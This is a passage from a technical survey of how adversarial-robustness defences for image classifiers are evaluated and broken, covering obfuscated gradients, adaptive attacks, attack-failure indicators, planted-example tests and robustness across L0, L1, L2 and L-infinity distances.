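The verdict is fair for MNIST. For comparison, adversarial training raised the exact minimum L-infinity distance on a small MNIST network by a factor of 4.2 in tests by Carlini, Katz and colleagues. But "almost no value" is too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance rose from below the usual budget of 0.5 to above it, and the average L-infinity distance rose from about 3.3 grey levels to 5.9. Carlini and Wagner say their L-infinity attack performs about equally well on both kinds of network, which doesn't match these averages.

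For the easiest target labels on CIFAR-10, the reported L-infinity distance falls from 0.0092 to 0.002. The 0.002 is probably a misprint. One grey level is about 0.004, so an average of 0.002 would mean that at least half of the images needed no change.

Some of the increase in distance on CIFAR-10 may come from the attack rather than the network. The measured distances are upper bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and an attack may search less efficiently when the logits are 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and average L2 distance (a correlation of −0.05). This is good evidence that a high temperature adds no robustness on MNIST, but it doesn't show whether the same is true on CIFAR-10.

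Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial images on an ordinary MNIST network, requiring the wrong label's logit to exceed all others by a margin κ, and tested the images on the distilled network. Every image transferred at κ = 40. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. They recommend transfer as a second test for any defence, because it still works when the defence blocks gradients completely.

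### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking: the adversarial examples remain, but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows directly from a defence's design. They describe three forms and a way around each:

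| Form | What goes wrong | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Part of the defence has no usable slope, or the arithmetic is unstable | Runs the defence normally to get the output, but uses a smooth substitute for that part when calculating the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence makes random changes, so each gradient is different | Averages the gradients over many random draws |
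| Exploding or vanishing gradients | The image passes through many rounds of computation, so the gradient becomes huge or tiny | Searches over a new variable that avoids those rounds |

The first technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and the second is Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

Thermometer encoding is a defence that causes shattered gradients. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.68 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 adds a seventh one. The slope of the encoding is therefore zero almost everywhere. With BPDA, the attacker still feeds the real code into the network but calculates the gradient as if each digit rose gradually. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the direction is good enough for the attack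 to work.

Xie and colleagues' defence, an example of stochastic gradients, enlarged each ImageNet picture to a random size and added a random border before classifying it. They tested an attack on a small set of fixed combinations of size and border, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random combinations and fooled the network on every image, counting a success only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

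The original and re-tested accuracies for some of these defences are below, all for an L-infinity budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Dataset | Original accuracy | Re-tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

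PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical pictures before classifying it.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison. The developers had trained the thermometer-encoded network on examples from a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and report circumventing six of these completely and one partially. The count of six needs some qualification, because the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy, and another of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not intended as a defence. Defense-GAN, the partial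 case, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

The budget for another of the six, Guo and colleagues' input transformations on ImageNet, is unclear because the text gives a root mean square change of 0.05 per value and the results table gives 0.005. On a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, these correspond to L2 distances of about 26 and 2.6. The smaller is within the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, but the larger is almost nine times that.

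Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims for the other two defences, both of which used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at 0.031. Na and colleagues' network kept only 15% at 0.015, but its developers had used a strong attack and claimed no more than 16%.

### Why a standard strong attack is only a minimum

Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence against an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is final, using everything known about it and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

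*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers.

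**Ensemble Diversity** combines several networks and trains them to rank the wrong classes differently. If one network ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, another should rank something else second. This is meant to make it harder to find one small change that fools all the networks. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.01.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that should mask gradients, but two results looked odd. The ensemble had appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02, with 30.4% accuracy compared with 27.8%. The iterative gradient sign attack had also been more effective than PGD, although the two differ only in their starting points.

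The attacks had used ten steps of ε/10 each, so a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. PGD starts at a random point, which may be close to the edge opposite the one it needs to reach. It may then have to move a pixel value by almost 2ε, but ten steps cover at most ε. This probably explains why PGD did worse.

Tramèr and colleagues improved the test one change at a time:

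| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48.4% |
| Three times the step size | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and colleagues' boundary-following attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Running PGD properly accounted for 41 of the 48 points. Increasing the number of steps beyond 250 made no difference, so the search had converged, yet PGD still missed adversarial examples for 7% of images. An attack that approaches from the other side of the decision boundary found them. The original evaluation included several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together.

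A tester could have broken this defence with a well-chosen set of standard attacks. That isn't true of every defence.

**k-Winners-Take-All.** Xiao and colleagues designed this defence to make gradients useless. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest outputs, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss forms a series of flat steps with sudden jumps between them. The gradient describes only the step the image is on.

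Tramèr and colleagues ignored the individual steps and estimated the overall slope by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image. They moved a little in that direction and repeated the process 100 times. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this cut accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained network, and from 13.1% to 0% for one without adversarial training. In Croce and Hein's re-test, the full AutoAttack left this defence with 18.5% accuracy, so a developer who relied on AutoAttack would have published an accuracy more than a hundred times too high.

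The custom attack calculates 2 million gradients per image, or about 4 million passes through the network, while AttackBench allows 2,000 passes. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker's computing power in this way is not meaningful, because a defence is no more robust if adversarial examples take longer to find.

Some defences try to recognise adversarial images and reject them. Roth and colleagues added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits changed in an unusual way. The detector caught examples from standard attacks because each attack leaves a trace. PGD drives the network to abnormally high confidence in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can change the label back.

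Roth and colleagues claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial images at a budget of 8/255. In an adaptive attack at the same budget, Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and changed the attacked image until the network gave the two nearly the same logits. The detector then caught 17% of the adversarial images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged the objective over random noise, it caught none. PGD with more steps would not have lowered the detection rate this far, because greater confidence in the wrong label makes an image easier to detect.

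### Simple signs of a weak attack

A tester can often discover that an attack is weak without designing a better one, because some patterns of results are impossible for a strong attack. Athalye and colleagues list most of the following checks:

- **Success should reach 100% as ε grows.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class.
- **A larger ε should raise the success rate.** One of DeepSec's MNIST results failed this check.
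- **More steps should make no difference by the end.** If they still lower the accuracy, the search hasn't finished.
- **Many steps should beat one step.** If a single step works better, the longer search has probably become stuck.
- **Black-box attacks should not win.** A white-box attacker can use any black-box method, so a better black-box result means that the white-box attack is missing something.
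- **Random search should not find examples that a gradient-based attack missed.** This applies even with 100,000 or more random points per image.

Some defence papers contained signs that their attacks were weak before anyone broke the defence. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, the developers reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack but 67% against adversarial images made on another network. A white-box attacker could also use those images, so the 67% result alone refuted the claim of 80% white-box robustness.

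Verma and Swami reported almost 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 for a group of networks based on error-correcting codes. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can score much above 10% on ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami noted that accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the implausibly high accuracy to an unstable series of logarithms and exponentials in the code. They removed these operations, switched to a logit-based loss and ran the attack five times for each wrong label. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 5%.

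A defence by Li and colleagues combines three generative networks. Random search reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 50% by trying a few thousand random changes per image. This was partly because the defence used random numbers and misclassified even unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it was misclassified.

An evaluation can show none of these signs and still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning in Roth and colleagues' results for the noise-based detector, partly because those results included little beyond the detection rates.

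### Six automatic indicators

In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into measurements that software can make while an attack runs:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the calculation returns an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, across 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradients, as in EOT |
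| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that fails | Save the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the real one | Redesign the attack to include the whole defence |
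| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Silent success affected the versions of PGD in four popular libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks. It occurred on 23% of images in the test of k-Winners-Take-All. Saving the best image found during the attack would apparently have cut the measured accuracy from 67% to about 44% without further computation.

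Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, fixed the failures the indicators revealed and reran the attacks. They also tried two untargeted versions of Auto-PGD, the attack in AutoAttack that sets its own step size. The table gives each defence's accuracy on 100 images.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
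| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Two sound evaluations used as controls triggered none. One tested an undefended network (0% accuracy) and the other an adversarially trained network (48%).

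The better of the two Auto-PGD versions was enough to break four of the seven defences. On the other three, it left accuracies of 12%, 28% and 51%. One version used cross-entropy loss and the other used DLR loss, and neither loss was reliably better. DLR worked against distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but did much worse against the two defences that reject suspicious images. On Deep Neural Rejection, the network often gives all classes nearly the same score, so the denominator of the DLR loss becomes extremely small.

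The distillation result shows how badly an attack can fail, but it is weak evidence about how robust distillation is. Pintor and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 0.5 for MNIST, and the accuracies of 95% to 99% suggest that this result is for MNIST. Any digit can be turned solid grey at that budget, so even a very robust classifier would do badly.

The indicators also raised doubts about six models with better reputations, most of them from RobustBench. With no limit on the perturbation, Auto-PGD still failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models. It failed on all ten for a model by Stutz and colleagues, which kept 90% accuracy at 8/255. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. The evidence doesn't fully support that claim for the first five, because the check used only ten images per model and the researchers didn't produce a stronger attack that lowered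 the reported accuracies. A search that gets stuck far from the original image may also have worked well close to it.

Pintor and colleagues say that when their indicators find no problem with an attack, this is only weak evidence that the defence is robust. The indicators detect known ways in which gradient-based attacks fail, and a different attack may still succeed. They compare this to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

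A smooth search does not measure robustness either. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded PGD's progress on small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The loss and gradient directions developed similarly on adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack itself by altering the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

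1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Create many random variations of the image well inside the budget, and one or more at exactly distance ε.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner variations in one class and the variations at distance ε in the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any image in the second class within ε.

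The variations at distance ε are the planted adversarial examples. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the test images. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a purely random search with about the same number of queries. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show much about the attack.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences, all of which claimed L-infinity robustness. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven defences:

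| Defence | Original test score | Problem | Corrected test score | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | 0.04 | The network's normalisation settings kept changing during the attack | 1.0 | 60.15% to at most 1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.26 | The attack ignored the defence's detector | 0.99 | 99% to below 12% |

The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence used 20 PGD steps and missed the planted adversarial example on 96% of the images, so its failure on the real network was no evidence of robustness. The corrected attack froze the normalisation settings and used 75 steps.

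The defence by Yang and colleagues includes a detector, so it needed two versions of the test. The detector must accept the planted examples in the regular version and reject them in the inverted version. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions.

A tester can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, still succeeded every time. The attacks ranked in the same order on the real defence, where PGD left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. In this case, a tester who dropped FAB to save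 time would have lost the most effective of the three attacks.

A test can also be so hard that even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the hardest setting, making the test easier until the attack passes, and then comparing the result with random search.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. For a defence by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy, because random search alone succeeded more than 75% of the time. Sen and colleagues used a sound attack but set it to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't reveal this error because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly.

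For four of the thirteen defences, the improved attacks broke the defence but still failed the test, which suggests that the true robust accuracy of these four defences may be even lower.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient. An attack may find the planted example and miss a natural one that is harder to reach. All thirteen evaluations were known to be flawed by the end of the study, so the result of eleven out of thirteen shows how often the test catches a flawed evaluation, but not how likely a defence is to be robust if its evaluation passes.

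### Automating the re-tests

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. The indicators automate part of the diagnosis, and software can save the best image or add more steps. But for a transfer failure or a search that gets stuck, someone still has to understand the defence and write a new loss.

Language models might eventually be able to break defences on their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they can do this with published defences. The benchmark includes the code of real defences and of simplified ones that resemble homework exercises. An agent tested on it broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, the success rate rose to 21% on the real defences but fell to 54% on the exercises.

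An agent's success on the exercises is therefore a poor guide to its success on research code. Language models have become much better at programming since these results from March 2025, so current agents would probably break more defences. An agent with the 2025 success rates could help find broken defences with little effort. Its failure on a new defence would be very weak evidence of robustness, because it also failed on about four out of five of the real defences in the benchmark.

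## Whether robustness under one distance carries over to another

Carlini and Wagner end their 2016 paper by advising developers of defences to ensure robustness under L2. They reason that a defence that stops their L2 attack will also stop their L0 and L-infinity attacks. If robustness under L2 implied robustness under L0 and L-infinity in general, an L2 test could be enough for all three distances.

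### Two readings of the L2 advice

For these three attacks, the advice is true almost by construction. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack in every round, so it finds nothing if the L2 attack fails in the first round. The L-infinity attack minimises the same objective f, but with a penalty on large changes instead of the L2 distance. In its first round the threshold τ is 1, so the penalty is zero and the attack accepts any image that produces the target label. A defence that makes the gradient of f useless will therefore probably stop all three attacks, and a developer learns little more from running all three than from running one.

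"Stop" has to mean here that the L2 attack finds no adversarial example of any size. Developers usually mean only that the examples it finds lie outside the budget. In that weaker sense, the advice follows from the inequalities between the distances only for very small L0 and L-infinity budgets. On MNIST, robustness to every L2 change of up to 2 guarantees robustness to changes of at most four pixels and to L-infinity changes of up to about 0.07, whereas the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3.

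In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tested directly whether robustness under one distance carries over to another. They trained each MNIST network against attacks under one distance, then attacked it under L-infinity (budget 0.3), L1 (10) and L2 (2). The table gives the accuracy on 1,000 digits, counting a digit as correct only if every attack under that distance failed.

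| Training | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| Against L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Against L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Against L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The L2-trained network lost almost all its accuracy under L-infinity attacks, so an L2 test could not replace an L-infinity test. Robustness carried over between L1 and L2, but not completely.

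A developer who had relied on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack alone would also have ranked the networks wrongly. Under that attack, the L-infinity-trained network had 78.4% accuracy and the L2-trained network had 74.5%. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels and no gradients, reduced the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%.

### Attacking L-infinity defences under other distances

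Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity-trained MNIST network under several distances. They compared it with an ordinary network, a network that rounds every pixel to black or white, and their own model, ABS. ABS learns a separate generative model of each digit and classifies an image as the digit whose model best reproduces it.

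| Model | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary design with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |

L-infinity training made the network more vulnerable under L0. Schott and colleagues fooled it by changing a median of 4 pixels, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. Their L0 attack adds random black and white dots until the model errs, then restores pixels one by one as long as the error remains. ABS was robust under L2 but weak under L-infinity, which is further evidence against treating L2 robustness as a proxy for L-infinity robustness.

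In Schott and colleagues' tests, the median L2 distance needed to fool Mądry and colleagues' network was 1.4, compared with 1.1 for an undefended network, and its accuracy at a distance of 1.5 was 27 points higher. Schott and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their result when they describe the perturbations that fool it as no larger than those for undefended networks. But the gain was far smaller than it had appeared under gradient-based attacks, which left at least 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left 37%. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5.

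Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. L-infinity training had produced filters that work as thresholds, with an output proportional to

max(x − 0.3, 0)

where x is a pixel value. Most MNIST pixels are completely black (0) or white (1). An L-infinity attacker who may raise a black pixel only to 0.3 never switches such a filter on. An L2 attacker can raise a few pixels to 0.8 and switch their filters on, but the filter's slope at x = 0 is zero, so the gradient gives no clue about which pixels to choose. This gradient masking probably also explains why Carlini and Wagner's attack did so badly on the same network in Brendel and colleagues' tests.

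Rounding pixels to black or white works in a similar way. With a threshold of 0.5, a change of 0.3 can't flip a black pixel. Under L2, however, an attacker only needs to move each pixel to the threshold, so a budget of 1.5 can flip nine black pixels, compared with two without rounding. Both designs rely on a feature of L-infinity on nearly binary images, and neither makes the network much better at recognising digits under other changes.

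The earliest of these cross-distance attacks came from Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Mądry and colleagues had invited researchers to attack their MNIST network within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Sharma and Chen ignored that limit and used EAD, which adds an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack:

minimise c · f(x + r) + β‖r‖₁ + ‖r‖₂²

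With β = 0, the attack is the original L2 attack. A larger β favours changes to fewer pixels. The perturbations were computed on three undefended networks and the images were then submitted to the defended one, so the attack never used the defended network's gradients.

At one confidence setting, 94.5% of the untargeted EAD examples fooled the defended network. The successful examples had an average L1 distance of 34, an L2 distance of 4.2 and an L-infinity distance (the largest change to any pixel) of 0.97. PGD reached its best success rate, 99.9%, at an L-infinity budget of 0.8, but with an average L1 distance of 271 and an L2 distance of 13.3. Sharma and Chen argue that the EAD images look less distorted despite their larger L-infinity distance. They support this with sample pictures, which are weaker evidence than a test with viewers. Their perturbations are also well above Tramèr and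 Boneh's L1 and L2 budgets, so Tramèr and Boneh's later experiments are better evidence that small changes are enough.

Training with a larger L-infinity budget did not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with budgets of 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to 10% or 11% even on unmodified digits, about what a network would score by giving every digit the same label.

Results on CIFAR-10 were less one-sided. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and about 7.84 in L1. The network they trained under L-infinity kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks, while the one trained under L1 kept 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L-infinity. An L1 guarantee at 7.84 would cover L-infinity changes only up to about 0.65/255, so L1 training gave much more L-infinity robustness than the inequalities imply. How far robustness carries over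 depends on the data and on which distance is used for training and which for the attack, and a developer can't predict it from the distances alone.

### A task where no model can have both

Tramèr and Boneh also constructed a simple task in which robustness under L-infinity rules out robustness under L1. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with high probability, say 95%.
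- Each of d weak features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ηy, where η = α/√d.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features matches the label about 98% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature so that they look exactly like those of the other class, while x₀ stays the same. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can instead flip x₀ between +1 and −1 without changing the weak features.

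An input with label +1 after the L-infinity attack has the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the L1 attack. In both, the strong feature usually points to +1 and the weak features together point to −1. No classifier can tell the two apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A classifier's average accuracy over the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, which is no better than guessing.

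Tramèr and Boneh point out that real data are much more complicated than the data the theorem assumes, so the theorem doesn't prove that image classifiers must face the same conflict. It does show that better training can't always remove such a conflict. On CIFAR-10, the conflict appears to be only partial, because the L1-trained network kept more than half of its accuracy under both distances.

### Whether a break under another distance refutes a defence

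Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network was just over 89% accurate under L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues' L-infinity attacks left the network with 88% accuracy, so the claim was nearly accurate, and no L2 or L1 attack can refute it. Schott and colleagues still say the defence "overfits" the L-infinity distance. Tramèr and Boneh call that description somewhat unfair, because the network does what its developers trained it to do.

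A practical reason to side with the defenders here is that if a successful attack under any distance counted as a refutation, a critic could always choose a new distance after seeing the defence. No classifier could then pass in a task like the one above. Fixing the distance in advance gives both sides a claim they can test.

The critics also have a good case. Mądry and colleagues describe their networks as "robust to a wide range of adversarial attacks" without naming a distance, and attacks that change only a few pixels contradict that description. Results from the Boundary Attack also corrected the L2 measurements they had published as part of their evidence. Sharma and Chen object that the L-infinity limit itself is unrealistic, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within it if a sparse change leaves the digit just as readable.

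A successful attack under another distance does not refute a claim of L-infinity robustness, but it does refute the broader claim that the model is "robust". The failure of the broader claim may matter more to someone deciding whether to use the model, unless the application restricts attackers to small L-infinity changes.

### Accuracy under the worst of several distances

A tester can extend the per-input rule for pools of attacks to get one figure for several distances. An image counts toward accuracy only if the model classifies the original correctly and withstands every attack under every distance, within the budget set for that distance. Many papers call the result union accuracy. It can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single distance, and it may be much lower if different images fail under different distances.

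One of Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks kept 65.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 62.5% under L1 attacks. From these figures alone, its worst-case accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both kinds of attack, could be anywhere from 28.2% to 62.5%. The measured value was 61.1%, so the two kinds of attack fooled the network on mostly the same images.

An average over distances can hide a serious weakness. The L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged about 44% over the two distances, but its worst-case accuracy was 16.4%. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar gap for ten models from RobustBench. Their average accuracy over several distances was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under L-infinity alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The L-infinity-trained models were consistently weakest under L1, which fits a warning by Scionis and colleagues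 that models robust to dense changes may be much weaker against sparse ones. The size of these drops depends on the budgets, since a larger L1 budget would increase them.

The choice of budgets can make one of the distances redundant. *S2O* (2026) evaluates CIFAR-10 models at two sets of budgets. One set is 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. Changing every value by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of 0.43, so every change within the L-infinity budget is also within the L2 budget. The other set is 8/255, 1.5 and 12, where some changes within the L-infinity budget exceed the L2 budget.

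Worst-case accuracy still covers only attackers who use one distance per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attackers who combine distances, for example by making one change within half of the L-infinity budget and another within half of the L1 budget. They prove that such mixtures add nothing against a linear classifier. On the CIFAR-10 network, the mixed attack lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They consider this consistent with the theory, although accuracy did fall by about three points. Mixing L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering another network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

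### Training for several distances

Adversarial training for several distances attacks each training image once under each distance. Tramèr and Boneh compared two ways to use the resulting examples. The "max" method trains only on the example with the highest loss, which corresponds to worst-case accuracy. The "avg" method trains on all of them and minimises their average loss. If the losses are 0.2 under L-infinity, 1.5 under L1 and 0.9 under L2, "max" uses only the L1 example, while "avg" minimises the mean, which is about 0.87.

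The last column of the results below is the worst-case accuracy one network could reach if it matched the best single-distance network under each distance and its failures under the different distances fell on the same images.

| Dataset and distances | Best single-distance training | "Avg" | "Max" | Without a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: L-infinity, L1, L2 | 6.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
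| CIFAR-10: L-infinity, L1 | 53.1% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |

Both methods improved on single-distance training, especially on MNIST, but neither reached the figure in the last column. On MNIST, gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall. The networks learned the same threshold filters as before, which kept the gradient-based attacks used in training from finding many L1 and L2 adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several distances, but both take a lot of computation.

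The CIFAR-10 figures may be somewhat too high, since Croce and Hein later concluded that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which proposes a rival training method called MSD, also argues that random restarts could lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures. This second objection seems weaker, because Tramèr and Boneh's published paper describes 20 restarts for the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10.

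Training time is another obstacle, because the time spent on attacks grows in proportion to the number of distances. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a general procedure that gives each distance its own budget and number of attack steps. For ImageNet, it uses only L-infinity and L1, which saves the time a separate L2 attack would take.

Recent methods have improved worst-case accuracy by a few points. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. It reports these worst-case accuracies over L1, L2 and L-infinity:

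| Dataset | MSD | ERMC, another earlier method | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

Both datasets have 100 classes, so the figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10. Even the best CIFAR-100 model failed on more than four in five images. An attacker could also target the component that selects the experts, so an attack has to account for it to give a reliable result.

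*S2O* claims the best worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both of its sets of budgets. It adds a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights to a training method by Jiang and Singh. One set of budgets makes L-infinity redundant, so the result at the other set (8/255, 1.5 and 12) is the better test of robustness under all three distances.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports accuracy averaged over several distances. On CIFAR-10, six training methods raised this average from 31.1% to between 52.9% and 54.0%. The paper's own method scored at the low end, 52.9%, but had the highest accuracy on unmodified images. The differences between the six are small, and ranking them by worst-case accuracy could produce a quite different order.

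## Reporting robustness at one perturbation size or along a curve

Worst-case accuracy over several distance metrics depends on the perturbation budget chosen for each one, and accuracy under a single metric also depends on its budget. Each test image has its own smallest adversarial perturbation, so researchers have to summarise thousands of perturbation sizes in a way that lets readers compare models.

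### Three summaries of the same results

Suppose that a minimum-norm attack finds the following L2 distances for five images, all of which both defences classify correctly before the attack:

| Image | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

These are some points on the two robustness curves, which show the share of images whose distance is greater than ε:

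| ε | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Defence B | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

A leads B by 40 points at ε = 0.5, the usual perturbation size for CIFAR-10, but trails by 40 points at ε = 0.75. Their curves cross at ε = 0.7, so which one ranks higher depends on the ε chosen for the comparison.

Robust accuracy at one ε is the height of the curve at that point. The median smallest perturbation is the ε at which the curve falls below half, which is 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B. The median requires no agreed budget, and a few extreme distances don't affect it. But it is still only one point on the curve, and B's higher median doesn't reflect the two images that fail at 0.3 or less.

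The average distance, which is also the area under the curve, is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B. It includes every image, but increasing one image's distance from 1.3 to 1.4 raises the average as much as increasing it from 0.2 to 0.3.

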